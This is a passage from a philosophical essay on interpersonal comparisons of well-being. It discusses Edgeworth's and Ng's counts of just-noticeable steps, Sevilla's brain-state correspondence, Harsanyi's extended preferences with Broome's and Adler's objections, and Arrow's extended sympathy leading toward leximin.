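Edgeworth then extended the principle from one person to everybody. Jevons was willing to compare a person's pleasures with one another but not with anybody else's, and Edgeworth replied that both comparisons involve the same sort of difficulties. A person's sensitivity and sense of time vary from one occasion to the next, much as they vary between people. We feel our own increments and only infer other people's, but Edgeworth thought we could compensate by taking more measurements, just as many observations with a poor instrument can be as good as a few with a better one.

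This reply works for random errors, but if we underestimate all of Ben's pleasures by the same factor, taking more measurements won't correct the error. The argument for equal increments is also weaker when applied to two people. It starts with someone who feels both increments and prefers one, but nobody feels both Ann's increment and Ben's, so nobody can notice that one is larger.

### Counting for Ann and Ben

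Ng (1996), in *Happiness Surveys*, made Edgeworth's proposal more precise. He noticed that a barely noticeable improvement in a house is worth far more than one in a cup of coffee, because people live in a house for years and finish a coffee in minutes. He therefore defined a "util" as a just perceivable increment of happiness that lasts for a just perceivable interval of time. He also excluded differences that people notice but don't care about. He can tell many shades of paint apart, but if he doesn't care which one is on his fence, the difference is worth no utils.

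Larger pleasures would be tedious to count directly, so Ng suggests counting the utils in a small one and working up from there, for example by asking people about gambles. Suppose that Ann and Ben each drink a cup of tea, and that we want to apply the result to the choice between P and L, where Ann prefers L and Ben prefers P. (Ann's figures for the drink are the ones Ng uses in his own example.)

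| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent drinking | 50 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Shortest interval in which pleasure is perceivable | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| Average pleasure, in just perceivable steps above neutral | 2 | 5 |
| Utils from the tea | 100 × 2 = 200 | 100 × 5 = 500 |
| Chance of getting the preferred option that is worth as much as the tea | 2.5% | 5% |
| Utils from getting the preferred option | 200 / 0.025 = 8,000 | 500 / 0.05 = 10,000 |

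If we move from P to L, Ann gains 8,000 utils and Ben loses 10,000, so P has the larger total. The count also gives the missing exchange rate between their vNM units. Ann's gain is two of her units, at 4,000 utils each, and Ben's loss is one of his, so one of Ben's units is worth two and a half of Ann's.

The step from tea to P and L assumes that people choose between gambles to maximize their expected happiness. Sevilla points out that the usual axioms for consistent choice don't include this assumption. Arrow and Rawls would have rejected it, since they thought such choices partly reflect a taste for gambling. Ng thinks he has shown that the numbers do measure felt satisfaction.

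Ng tried out his questionnaire on 41 graduate students in Beijing, most of them in economics, after explaining it to them for about an hour. He admits that the explanation may have influenced their answers. The students estimated that a serving of something they moderately liked to eat or drink gave them 413 utils on average, with a standard deviation of 514. Either some of them enjoyed their snacks many times more than others or they counted very differently, and we can't tell which from the questionnaire. Some averages are also hard to believe. About 58% said that a big improvement in a personal relationship would greatly increase their happiness, and 61% said that a big deterioration would greatly reduce it. Yet on average they put the improvement at a gain of 787,000 utils a week and the deterioration at a loss of only 119,000, which suggests that a few students wrote down enormous numbers.

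### A finer palate

An extrapolator could count the steps more reliably than a student with a pencil, but even a perfect count would not show whether Ben's steps are smaller than Ann's.

Suppose Ben takes a course in tea tasting and learns to distinguish twice as many grades of pleasantness between a dull cup and a delicious one, so his count doubles. He may now enjoy tea twice as much, but it seems at least as likely that he enjoys it about as much as before and has become better at noticing small differences. If Ben was already more discriminating than Ann when we counted, and each of his steps was half as intense as hers, his loss of 10,000 utils equalled 5,000 of hers. Since Ann gains 8,000, L would be better than P after all.

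Edgeworth saw a version of this objection. A rise in temperature can feel larger at one time than at another, even when a physicist would say it is the same rise. He answered, with some hesitation, that for pleasure the felt amount is what matters. On this view, there are no changes in pleasure too small for anyone to feel, although there can be changes in temperature too small for a coarsely marked thermometer to show.

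This is a good reply, but a row of three cups raises a problem for it. Suppose Ann can't tell 2 spoons of sugar from 1.95, or 1.95 from 1.9, but prefers 2 to 1.9. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) point out in *Weighted Utilitarianism* that such cases are typical of people who can't perceive very small differences, though they still think limited perception makes it possible to compare utility differences between people. If Ann's pleasure never changed without her noticing, the cups with 2 and 1.95 spoons would be equally pleasant, and so would the cups with 1.95 and 1.9. The cups with 2 and 1.9 would then be equally pleasant too, but she can tell they aren't, so her pleasure must have changed somewhere by an amount too small for her to notice. One noticeable step can contain several of these smaller changes, and Ben's steps may not contain as much change as Ann's.

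The example of the three cups is a stronger objection to Edgeworth's unit than to hedonic realism. If pleasure has a real intensity that people perceive imperfectly, some differences in pleasure should be too small to notice, and a model of the brain might even detect these differences.

Ng has also tried to derive the equality of the steps from more basic axioms. The main one is, roughly, that if at least half the population prefers x to y and nobody prefers y to x, then x is better for society. Suppose Ann gains just enough to notice and Ben loses slightly too little to notice. The axiom counts this as an improvement, and it still does if Ann and Ben swap places. As the gap between "just enough" and "slightly too little" shrinks to nothing, a just noticeable gain for one must exactly balance a just noticeable loss for the other.

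The derivation begins with an axiom about what is better for society, which is an odd foundation for judgments that Ng regards as factual. If Ben is a poor judge of his own feelings, he could lose a lot of pleasure without noticing, and the axiom would let Ann's barely noticeable gain outweigh his loss. Someone who doubts that the two steps are equally intense will doubt the axiom for the same reason.

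Anyone who accepts the count and wants to maximize the total must also accept that people with more steps can have a stronger claim to resources. Edgeworth accepted this. He compared the problem to dividing fuel among engines of different efficiency, and concluded that people with a greater capacity for pleasure should generally have more means and more pleasure. He made an exception for famine, when he thought shares should be equal. He also believed that capacity for pleasure rises with evolution and that one could already judge it roughly, a belief that favored the educated classes of 1881. But an unwelcome conclusion about who should get what is not evidence that the measurement is wrong, because one could accept the measurement and refuse to maximize the total.

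### Two identical brains

A realist can give up Edgeworth's unit and still argue that comparisons between people are possible. Suppose that Ann had a mild toothache on Monday and has an agonizing one on Tuesday. Suppose also that on Tuesday there is another woman, Anna, whose brain is physically identical to Ann's. Then:

1. Ann's pain on Tuesday is worse than her pain on Monday.
2. People with identical brain states have identical mental states, so Anna's pain is exactly as bad as Ann's on Tuesday.
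3. Anna's pain is therefore worse than Ann's pain on Monday.

Because the conclusion compares one person's pain with another's, anyone who accepts the premises has to accept that such comparisons sometimes make sense.

Sevilla calls the premise about identical brains "minimal supervenience" and defends it, and he considers any view that denies it occult. He thinks the premise conflicts with the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that a perfect physical copy of a person could exist without any mental states. But Chalmers's claim is about what would be possible if the laws of nature were different, and the argument only needs the premise to hold in the actual world.

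A more serious objection is that calling Tuesday's pain worse may mean only that Ann would rather have Monday's. In that case there is no amount of pain for Anna to share, only a preference that each woman has about her own toothaches. But this reading seems to get the explanation backwards. Ann would rather have Monday's toothache because Tuesday's hurts more. A newborn can presumably be in more pain at one time than at another, though it has no preference about which to relive. So the argument seems to succeed against a sceptic who grants that pains have intensities within one life.

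It doesn't show how to compare Ann with Ben, whose brain is different, or how far comparisons extend as two brains gradually come to differ. Sevilla discusses a method from the philosopher John Broome that doesn't need a full duplicate. Suppose that the goodness of a life depends only on certain features, and not on who lives it. If there are two such lives that either Ann or Ben could lead, we have two exact matches, which are enough to fix the exchange rate. Say that Ann's vNM utilities for the two lives are 2 and 8, and Ben's are 1 and 3. The difference between the lives is then six of Ann's units and two of Ben's, so one of Ben's is worth three of Ann's, and P is better than L. Sevilla thinks this method is correct. But he adds that the relevant features include how people feel about their lives, so we would already have to compare Ann's feelings with Ben's to know that the lives match.

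### Matching feelings to brain states

Sevilla's own solution is a principle that he calls type correspondence, on which a mental state of a given type occurs if and only if a brain state of a corresponding type occurs. This covers more than duplicates, because Ann's and Ben's brains can differ in many ways and still both contain the type of state that goes with pain. His argument has four steps:

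1. How well off people are depends on their evaluative attitudes.
2. These attitudes vary in intensity.
3. Every difference in intensity that a person can detect by introspection corresponds to some difference in the brain.
4. Someone who knew the correspondence could therefore examine two brains and tell whether both people feel an attitude equally strongly and, if not, who feels it more.

His main example is pain, which he links to activity in a brain region called the anterior cingulate cortex, though the principle doesn't depend on that link.

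Sevilla offers this as an answer to the old problem of how anyone can know what goes on in another person's mind. Behaviour is an imperfect guide, since people in pain don't always say "ouch" and people sometimes say it when they aren't in pain. Brain states are a better guide if they correspond to mental states without exception, because other people can observe them. He thinks it may take centuries to develop mind-reading that is precise enough. In *Welfare economics*, Ng gives a similar timescale for his imagined "eudaimonometer", an instrument that would measure a person's level of happiness from some reaction in the brain.

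But scientists have to discover the correspondence by asking people how they feel or watching what they do, and Sevilla has just called that evidence imperfect. He raises this objection himself and replies that people's words and behaviour deserve more trust in "privileged circumstances", such as a laboratory experiment or a carefully designed survey, than in everyday life.

Laboratories can reduce lying, carelessness and the wish to please, but they don't give people a common scale. Suppose that Ann and Ben both call their pain a 4 out of 10, while the relevant brain activity measures 20 in Ann and 30 in Ben. Perhaps equal activity means equal pain, and Ben hurts more than Ann but uses lower numbers for the same pain. Or perhaps equal numbers mean equal pain, and Ben's brain needs more activity to produce the same feeling. Within each person, more activity goes with a higher number, so both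 hypotheses fit the data. To choose between them, we need a linking principle, a claim about which physical or functional property makes one experience count as stronger than another. Type correspondence implies that such a property exists but leaves open whether it is total activity, activity relative to the person's own maximum, or something else.

Realists can reply that other sciences began in much the same way. Edgeworth thought hedonism might be where the study of heat was before that study became exact. Nobody could check the first thermometers against the true temperature, but physicists still learned what temperature is by looking for the quantity that explained the most. Similarly, a theory that explained how injuries, drugs and attention affect everyone's pain would give us a reason to prefer its linking principle to the alternatives. The analogy is encouraging but incomplete,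 because heat flows from the hotter to the colder of two touching bodies, and nothing comparable happens between Ann's toothache and Ben's.

Sevilla mentions a possible substitute, a technology that would connect two brains or reconstruct one person's brain states in another. Ann could then feel Ben's toothache and compare it with her own. But he notes that she would have to keep some of her own brain states for it to be Ann who feels it. If the toothache seems mild to her, it may be mild for Ben too, or her own brain may be weakening it.

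Evolution gives the realist some further support. Ng compares an ant bite with being thrown into boiling water. Pain evolved to protect animals from harm, and boiling water is a far greater threat than an ant, so he is almost certain that the water would hurt you more than the ant would hurt him. This partly connects everyday judgements with a real quantity, which Freeman had not done for his comparison of life and dinner. But natural selection works through behaviour, and an animal that felt everything three times as strongly would behave the same way. Evolution therefore explains why boiling water hurts each of us more than an ant bite does. To conclude that you and Ng feel pain on about the same scale, we also have to assume that brains as similar as human brains produce feelings of similar strength. That assumption is reasonable for extreme cases, but much less secure when the answer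 depends on a factor of two.

### What pleasure leaves out

A reliable hedonimeter would still measure only part of what many people care about. Ng asked 41 of his students about their aims. Nineteen aimed to maximize their own happiness, another 19 put their own happiness first but would accept a net loss of it to help others, and three were not mainly pursuing anybody's happiness. Ng found the agreement remarkable and suggested that most of those who disagreed had probably mistaken means for ultimate ends. It seems fairer to conclude that nearly all the students valued somebody's happiness, but fewer than half aimed only at their own.

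Sevilla considers people who don't want to be deceived. Suppose a woman has true friends in one possible life and false friends in another, and never discovers the difference. On some theories of well-being, the life with false friends is worse for her because she doesn't get what she wants. But her brain could be in the same state in both lives, so a model of her brain alone would be the same for both. On those theories, the argument from duplicates works for pain but fails for well-being. Sevilla replies that we still need to know her attitudes, because how much worse off she is depends on how strongly she objects to having false friends. An extrapolator could combine its model of her with information about her friends.

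Vlaovic (2006), in *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*, starts from desire instead of pleasure. He adopts the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory that to desire something is, roughly, for the brain to treat it as a reward in learning, and he argues that facts about this kind of learning make interpersonal comparisons true. This account could cover desires whose fulfilment brings no pleasure, such as a grandmother's wish for her grandchildren to prosper after her death. But Vlaovic assumes Schroeder's theory is correct, and he is mainly concerned with whether true comparisons exist, not with how anyone could know them. The problem about Ann's and Ben's brain activity would also arise here, because equally large learning signals in two brains need not mean equally strong desires.

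Sevilla leaves open whether a person's many attitudes combine into one overall attitude whose intensity measures how well their life is going, or whether the self is too fragmented for that. If the self is too fragmented, an extrapolator might establish that Ann's toothache hurts more than Ben's and that Ben is lonelier than Ann, but there would be no further fact about which of them is worse off.

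## Harsanyi's position: comparing by imagining oneself as the other person

Someone choosing between leading Ann's life and leading Ben's can consider each life as a whole and say which she would rather have, without knowing how toothache and loneliness combine into one overall feeling. Harsanyi based his account of interpersonal comparison on choices of this kind, and he thought the correct answers depended on psychological laws that hold for everybody. His account is therefore the closest academic precursor to the idea that a machine could discover comparisons by modelling minds.

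Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, illustrate extended preferences with two people in a restaurant. Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. These ordinary preferences form two separate rankings, which don't compare her dinner with his. But Makena might also rank four other possibilities: eating meat or fish as herself, with her own tastes, and eating meat or fish as Laurence, with his. A preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another situation is an extended preference, and whoever has it is the spectator. Makena's extended preferences put all four possibilities in a single ranking, so they include comparisons between her and Laurence.

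Her own tastes could easily distort the comparison. If she imagines eating Laurence's fish with her own palate, she will think his dinner is bad. Harsanyi therefore wanted the spectator to imagine having the other person's tastes, education, social background and values as well as his circumstances. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, quotes Harsanyi's name for this exercise, "imaginative empathy". Extended preferences that people form this way are called empathetic preferences. The exercise follows the principle of acceptance from Harsanyi's 1977 book. As Gandjour (2024) reports in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, this principle requires the spectator to define each person's interests by that person's own preferences, not by what anybody else thinks is good for him.

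### One spectator and two lives

In the earlier choice between P and L, Ann's vNM utility is 1 under P and 3 under L, and Ben's is 3 under P and 2 under L. Dora, the spectator, imagines being each of them under each option. Suppose she would least like to be Ann under P and most like to be Ben under P. We give these lives the numbers 0 and 1, and find the numbers for the other two by offering her gambles, as we did with Carla. Suppose these are 0.8 for being Ann under L and 0.5 for being Ben under L.

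| | Under P | Under L | Change from P to L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 0 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Being Ben | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| An equal chance of being either | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 |

All four numbers come from one person's utility function, so we can compare the differences between them. Two of Ann's units come to 0.8 on Dora's scale and one of Ben's comes to 0.5, so one of Ben's units is worth 1.25 of Ann's. That is less than 2, so L is better if we add up the gains.

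The last row of the table uses an idea from a short note that Harsanyi published in 1953. He suggested that we judge a society morally by asking how we would like to live in it with an equal chance of being any of its members. Dora would choose L in that position. Under the general rule for comparing gains through coin tosses, her choice also means that Ann's gain is larger than Ben's loss.

The principle of acceptance restricts Dora's answers. If Ann gives a third option, M, a utility of 2, she is indifferent between M and a coin toss between P and L. Dora must then rate being Ann under M halfway between 0 and 0.8, even if Dora is more cautious than Ann and would pay to avoid the coin toss. In general, Dora's numbers for being Ann must be Ann's utilities multiplied by some positive number and shifted by a constant. Her numbers for being Ben must relate to his utilities in the same way. Harsanyi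 called the multipliers conversion ratios.

But the principle doesn't determine how large the ratios are. Dora could respect all of Ann's and Ben's tastes and still assign 0.1 to being Ben under L. Ben's loss would then be 0.9, and P would win. Gandjour repeats Weymark's objection that conversion ratios merely put everyone on a uniform scale and so fail to capture how intense anyone's preferences are. That objection would be fair if the spectator could choose the ratios freely, but Harsanyi thought that psychological facts determined them.

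### Hidden differences and actual ones

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi divided the difficulty of comparing different people's satisfactions into a metaphysical problem and a psychological one.

The metaphysical problem is that two people could be alike in everything an observer could detect, including their choices and reactions, yet one might conceivably get far more satisfaction out of life than the other. Jevons had the same worry about a mind a thousand times more susceptible than its neighbour. Harsanyi thought we have no good reason to suppose such a hidden difference. He assumed that people respond alike once we have allowed for the known differences between them, and later named this assumption the "similarity postulate". Gandjour reports that Harsanyi defended it on pragmatic grounds, as the simplest and least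 arbitrary hypothesis available.

This seems a good answer to Jevons. If Ben matched Ann in every detectable respect, supposing that he had a thousand times her sensitivity would add a difference that explains nothing. But how many cases the answer covers depends on what an observer can detect. Two people who choose and react alike may have quite different brains. An extrapolator would see that difference and have a reason to suspect that their satisfactions differ, while an observer limited to their behaviour would have none. The appeal to simplicity also works only against someone who believes in hidden satisfactions of different sizes, because a sceptic who thinks that there is no common quantity has an even simpler hypothesis.

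The psychological problem is that actual people differ in what they inherit, how they grow up and what happens to them, and someone who compares a monk's satisfactions with a gambler's has to allow for these differences. Harsanyi treated this task as difficult but empirical. He concluded that whether the weights in a sum of utilities have an objective basis or reflect the judge's own values depends on how much factual information the judge has about the people involved. If Dora knew enough about Ann and Ben, she would arrive at the same conversion ratios as any other well-informed spectator.

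*The homeless observer* (Fontaine, 2010) traces how Harsanyi's interests shifted between 1950 and the mid-1960s from empathetic understanding to game theory, and from what social scientists don't know about people to what people don't know about one another.

### One function for everybody

Harsanyi's reason for expecting well-informed spectators to agree is an argument about the causes of tastes. In the version that Harsanyi gave in his dictionary entry, it goes roughly as follows:

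1. Ann and Ben would get different amounts of satisfaction from the same resources, because their tastes differ.
2. Their tastes have causes in their genes, education and experience. Let R stand for a complete list of the psychological characteristics that result from these causes and explain why people's utility functions differ.
3. Anyone with Ann's R would respond to every situation as Ann does.
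4. A single function V(situation, R) therefore covers everybody. It gives Ann's utilities if we put in her R, and Ben's if we put in his.

The function V represents the laws of psychology, which are the same for all of us. If we knew them, we could compare Ann under L with Ben under P by working out V for each. Harsanyi conceded that we know very little about these laws and have to rely on imperfect estimates of V, which are likely to be worst for people from a very different culture. But V has a correct value even when we estimate it badly.

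On this view, Dora's imagination is a crude way to estimate V, and she needs it only because nobody has worked out the laws. An extrapolator that knew the laws could calculate V directly, and the weights would then be as objective as the rest of psychology.

The French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm stated the underlying idea more generally. If two people's preferences differ, something must explain the difference. If that explanation is included in what people rank, so that they rank whole packages of circumstances and causes of taste, everyone should have the same fundamental preference. That shared preference could then be the basis for comparisons between people.

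### Liking comfort more with age

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, argues that this step is a mistake, and that a simple case makes the mistake obvious. Suppose that your preferences between comfort and excitement depend on your age. With c for the amount of comfort, e for the amount of excitement and t for your age in years, your utility is

U = (t/100) · log c + (1 − t/100) · log e

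The older you are, the more weight you give to comfort. If we hold comfort at 100 and excitement at 10, and take logarithms to base 10, U is 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50. The higher value at 50 is not evidence that you would rather be 50, or would be better off then. If we divide U by t/100, we get another function that represents exactly the same preferences between comfort and excitement at every age, but it falls from 6 at age 20 to 3 at age 50. Age is a cause of your preferences here. You may also have preferences about how old you are, but the formula doesn't represent them.

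The same applies to V, Harsanyi's function, which contains a preference ordering for each possible R but nothing that relates one ordering to another. Suppose V gives the utilities used so far for Ann and Ben, and a second function, V*, is identical except that it triples the numbers for anyone with Ben's characteristics. Both functions correctly predict every choice anyone would make, in any gamble and after any upbringing. Yet the sum of utilities favours L under V and P under V*. The laws of choice are the same either way, so someone who knew all of them would still not know which function to use.

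Kolm hoped to avoid this by letting people have preferences about the causes themselves. Broome replies that contemplating a cause of one's preferences doesn't free one from its influence. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's character, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's character, because an academic has a slight chance of adding to knowledge. He knows he would value knowledge less if he were a financial adviser, but he still values it now. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference because she values an opulent life. Both can observe the principle of acceptance, since it covers only how to rank different lives that the same adviser might lead. They share all the psychological laws but disagree about whether the academic's life or the adviser's is better.

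Broome finds a second argument mixed in with the first. If Dora had all of Ann's characteristics, nothing of Dora would be left. So Ann's life would be exactly as good for Dora as it is for Ann, and it must be equally good for anyone else who imagines living it. If people prefer whatever is better for them, everyone must rank the lives the same way.

Broome accepts all of this except the last step. Dora's preference can't make Ann's life under L better than Ben's under P, so it could at most be evidence of which is better, and only if it is rational and well informed. He doubts that either he or the financial adviser is irrational or ignorant. He thinks life contains different kinds of goods, and that no objective scale ranks every amount of one against every amount of another. He suspects that those who expect agreement assume a life is good only insofar as it contains some single thing,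 such as happiness.

This seems right about preferences, but Broome is still sure that we can make interpersonal comparisons. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he concludes that the view that all knowledge of well-being comes from preferences is false, because it is incompatible with these comparisons.

### Whether Sue Dean could be Cleopatra

Adler objects to the act of imagination itself, an earlier stage of Harsanyi's account. He describes Sue Dean, born in 1980, who has to rank a possible life of Cleopatra against a possible life of Shakespeare. Sue could have been a playwright or a prisoner, but plausibly she couldn't have been born in the first century BC, because anyone born then would have been somebody else. If so, a spectator who imagines having all of Cleopatra's attributes is imagining something impossible. Adler doubts that a preference between two impossibilities has much to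 do with well-being.

He considers some ways around the problem. Sue might ignore the attributes she couldn't have had, but some of these may affect how well the life goes. She might instead think "I am Cleopatra" as make-believe, the way an actor takes on a role. But our reasons for liking stories have little to do with wanting to live them. Given the stories of a contented accountant and of an addict who loses everything and dies just after resolving to recover, Sue might prefer the addict's story and still much prefer the accountant's life. She might also forget who she is before she chooses, but then she would lack information that a sensible choice requires.

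Greaves and Lederman think that extended preferences make better sense than this. They use a philosophers' example, a madman named Heimson who believes that he is David Hume. Heimson may know that Heimson and Hume are different people, so he needn't believe the impossible claim that Heimson is Hume. His delusion is the belief he would express by saying "I am Hume". Any account of belief has to allow for such beliefs about who one is, and we can then allow for preferences of the same kind. Makena can prefer being Laurence without forgetting who she is. A sick woman can prefer to be well while knowing that she will stay sick, and we can likewise have preferences about being other people while knowing that we never will be. These I-preferences are odd, but they seem coherent, and the objection from identity is not what stops Harsanyi's method from working.

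Adler proposes replacing empathy with sympathy, by which he means care and concern. Dora stays who she is, cares about Ann and ranks P and L for Ann's sake. This also helps with spectators who choose for the wrong reasons. In an example Gandjour quotes from Adler, a perfectly impartial spectator doesn't mind whether she is the member of a society who earns $20,000 or the one who earns $100,000, because the society as a whole is the same either way. Her indifference doesn't show that the two are equally well off. Someone who cared specifically about the poorer person would want him to have more.

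Dora can use her concern for Ann to judge whether L is better for Ann than P. That concern isn't enough to decide whether Ann under L is better off than Ben under P, so Adler relies on Dora's judgments about well-being for that comparison. Greaves and Lederman object that this gives up the attempt to derive comparisons from preferences, because Dora must already believe that one person is better off than the other. An extrapolator with a perfect model of Dora could reproduce her judgment about Ann and Ben, as a program modelled on Freeman would have reproduced his judgment about life and dinner, but the model wouldn't show whether her judgment was true.

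### Whether gambles measure well-being

Even if all spectators agreed exactly with Dora's numbers, those numbers would still come from her choices among gambles. Sen and Weymark argued that nothing Harsanyi said shows that such numbers measure well-being.

Dora's table shows why this matters. Suppose well-being in each of the four lives is the square of her number. The lives keep their order, with values of 0, 0.25, 0.64 and 1 instead of 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and Dora makes the same choices as before. Only our description of her changes: she is now cautious about well-being, willing to give up some of it on average to avoid a bad result. But Ann now gains 0.64 from the move to L and Ben loses 0.75, so P has more total well-being even though Dora would still choose L.

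Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* describes how Harsanyi and Sen failed to engage with each other's views on this point. Sen believed he had a notion of the size of a person's gains that did not depend on gambles. In a dialogue he invented, one character asks what these numbers could mean if they have no connection with observed behaviour, and the other answers that they reflect his introspection. Harsanyi replied that Sen would still use vNM utilities to choose policies while refusing to call them welfare, which Harsanyi considered an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

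Greaves suggests that Harsanyi and Sen may have had different ideas about what gives a word its meaning. Perhaps Harsanyi thought that a quantity needs a procedure for measuring it, and Sen that we can grasp some quantities by intuition alone. Greaves rejects both ideas. She tentatively holds that before decision theory existed, "well-being" didn't refer to any one scale. It was clear enough which outcomes were better for a person, but the word's meaning didn't determine whether the steps between them had the sizes of Dora's numbers, of their squares or of something else. Harsanyi then made the word precise in one reasonable way. If so, the dispute is about words, and Harsanyi didn't confuse vNM utility with another quantity that people were already talking about.

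This is a plausible account of a word as broad as "well-being". A hedonic realist would disagree about pain, because they think Ann's toothache was worse on Tuesday than on Monday by a definite amount, whether or not she ever thinks about a gamble. But if Greaves is right, an extrapolator couldn't study Dora or anyone else to find out whether to square Dora's numbers, so its designers would have to say what they meant by a gain.

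Greaves defends Harsanyi only on how to measure the sizes of changes in well-being within one person's life. She sets aside comparisons between people. She also accepts the criticism that his theorems about adding utilities establish at most a weighted sum of well-being, so they don't determine how much weight Ben's well-being gets.

### A machine that knows every psychological law

Harsanyi asked people to imagine each other's lives because they didn't know V. An extrapolator with complete knowledge of psychology wouldn't have that limitation. It would know how Ann would have chosen if she had grown up in Ben's family. It might also settle whether the admirers of esoteric art in Harsanyi's example really enjoy it, by tracing what makes them say they do.

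His argument also gives the machine a definite starting point. The scale we choose for a person can depend only on R, so two people with the same R must have the same scale, and we can compare their gains directly. We can't extend this to Ann and Ben just by linking them through a long series of possible people who each differ slightly from the next, because small changes in the scale can compound. If each of a hundred steps from Ann to Ben multiplies the scale by 1.011, the total factor is about 3, and if no step changes it, the factor is 1. Both assumptions are smooth and fit all the same choices. The second is simpler only relative to the scale we began with. If we had started with V*, which triples Ben's numbers, leaving the scale unchanged would have meant keeping the factor of 3.

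The machine could also work out every possible spectator's extended preferences, including those Dora would have with full information and plenty of time. If all these spectators agreed that Ann gains more than Ben loses, that would be an impressive fact about people. Where they disagree, the machine would need a way to combine their views, a problem Arrow also had to consider. Greaves and Lederman argue that any theory built from extended preferences has one of three problems: its comparisons contradict what people prefer for their own lives, it leaves a great many pairs of lives incomparable, or it makes the link between preference and well-being implausibly holistic, with no independent facts underlying it.

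Harsanyi describes tastes as abilities to derive satisfaction from resources, so he can also be read as treating satisfaction as a real quantity in people's minds. On that reading, V and V* are rival hypotheses about how much satisfaction Ben gets, and at most one of them is true. An extrapolator that knew the true laws of satisfaction would know the exchange rate and would not need spectators. But those laws would have to include a linking principle, which choices alone could never reveal, because V and V* predict the same choices.

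## Arrow's position: extended sympathy ranks situations but does not measure gains

Harsanyi's functions V and V* differ on how much Ben gains and loses, but no possible choice would show which is right. Kenneth Arrow thought that in such a case there is no right answer. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". His reason was Leibniz's principle of the identity of indiscernibles, which holds that two things with all the same properties are one thing. Arrow took it to imply that only observed differences can explain anything. Tripling Ben's utilities doesn't change his choices, so on this view the original and tripled numbers describe the same man.

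Harsanyi also refused to believe in hidden differences, but he concluded that people who respond alike get equal satisfaction. Arrow's principle doesn't support that conclusion, because calling two satisfactions equal is also a comparison.

### Whether a brain model would change the evidence

Arrow's argument relies on the principle that only observable differences count. In his early work, he also holds that all we can observe about a person's tastes is how she ranks the options. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, traces this strictness to the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. He considers their standard harmful in welfare economics, which he thinks should be about human feelings. Taken literally, the standard makes it meaningless to ask whether someone has feelings or merely behaves as if they did.

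Pearce imagines having to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x. A messenger then tells him that the four didn't seem very interested and wanted to go back to playing, but the fifth said that x would plunge her into a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. No child's ranking has changed, yet Pearce now leans towards y, and most people would probably agree with him. The example shows that rankings leave out something we want to know when we choose for others. The messenger reported things he had observed, so the example refutes the narrow view of what we can observe but not Arrow's principle.

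Brain data could widen that view further. Pearce mentions verbal reports and neurological data as evidence that economists might admit, and says that what counts as meaningful depends on which data we admit and on the "bridging assumptions" we use to interpret them. If we admit brain states, cheerful Mack and gloomy Jenny are no longer indiscernible, even though they make all the same choices, and Arrow's reason for dismissing the difference between them would not apply.

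But his reason would still apply to Ann and Ben. Even a complete record of both their brains fits more than one exchange rate until we add a linking principle, one of Pearce's bridging assumptions. If two linking principles fit every observation equally well, Arrow's principle implies there is no real difference between them. A hedonic realist can reject Arrow's principle and hold that Ben's pain has a definite strength whether or not anyone can detect it. Someone who accepts Arrow's principle would need an observation that favours one linking principle over the other.

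### Ranking situations and people together

Arrow accepted one kind of comparison, though always with reservations. In the 1963 edition of his book, he discussed ordinal judgments that situation x for person A is better or worse than situation y for person B. He called this extended sympathy and noted its long history in ethics. *La simpatía extendida y la posibilidad de la elección social* (Arrow, 2014), a Spanish translation of a 1978 paper, defends such judgments as hypothetical choices.

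Arrow argued that preferences already cover options that nobody can have. Someone who is ill would rather be well even if no cure exists, and discovering a cure would only give us a way to test that preference. He proposed counting everything that determines a person's satisfaction as a good, including both wine and the ability to enjoy it. Ann can give Ben her wine but not her ability to enjoy it. Arrow thought this limits which options are feasible but doesn't affect how we may rank them. Once the list of goods is complete, he thought, everyone must rank the possible combinations in the same way.

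This last step is close to Harsanyi's argument from common causes, and Broome's objection applies to it too. But Arrow wanted only a ranking, which is much less than Harsanyi wanted. He also stayed fairly close to his own principle, replacing the choices people make with the choices they would make if they could. A machine that models minds should be good at predicting those hypothetical choices. It could work out whether Dora, our spectator, would choose to be Ann under L or Ben under P if somebody offered her both lives.

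Dora's preferences among gambles on whose life she will lead would also yield numbers, as in Harsanyi's method, but Arrow's objection to treating vNM utilities as measures of gains applies to these numbers too.

### From a ranking to a rule

Suppose we add a third option, Q, to P and L. Dora ranks all six combinations of option and person from 1 (worst) to 6 (best), and keeps the four that involve P or L in the same order as before.

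| Option | Ann's position | Ben's position | Worse-off person | Better-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| L | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Ann prefers L to Q and Ben prefers Q to L, so unanimity doesn't rank the two. But suppose Ann and Ben traded places in L, putting Ann in position 3 and Ben in position 5. Both would prefer this swapped version to Q. If it doesn't matter who is in which position, the swapped version is exactly as good as L, so L is also better than Q.

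This is an application of the Suppes–Sen grading principle, named after the philosopher Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. To use it, we match the worst-off person under one option with the worst-off under the other, the second worst-off with the second worst-off, and so on. If nobody in the first group is worse off than their counterpart and at least one person is better off, the first option is better. Anyone who accepts level comparisons and thinks everybody counts equally will find the principle hard to reject. But it often gives no answer. It can't rank P against L, for example, because P has both the lowest position and the highest.

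Leximin ranks situations by their worst-off person, breaking ties by the next worst-off, and it always gives an answer. It ranks L first, then Q, then P, because their worst-off people are in positions 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Leximax starts with the best-off person instead and ranks P first.

In the 1970s, the philosopher Steven Strasnick and the economist Peter Hammond independently found arguments that lead from Dora's kind of ranking to leximin. The Belgian economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers combined their results, and Arrow's paper follows this synthesis. It requires a social rule to meet five conditions:

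1. To rank two options, we need to know only how well off people are under those two.
2. It doesn't matter who is in which position.
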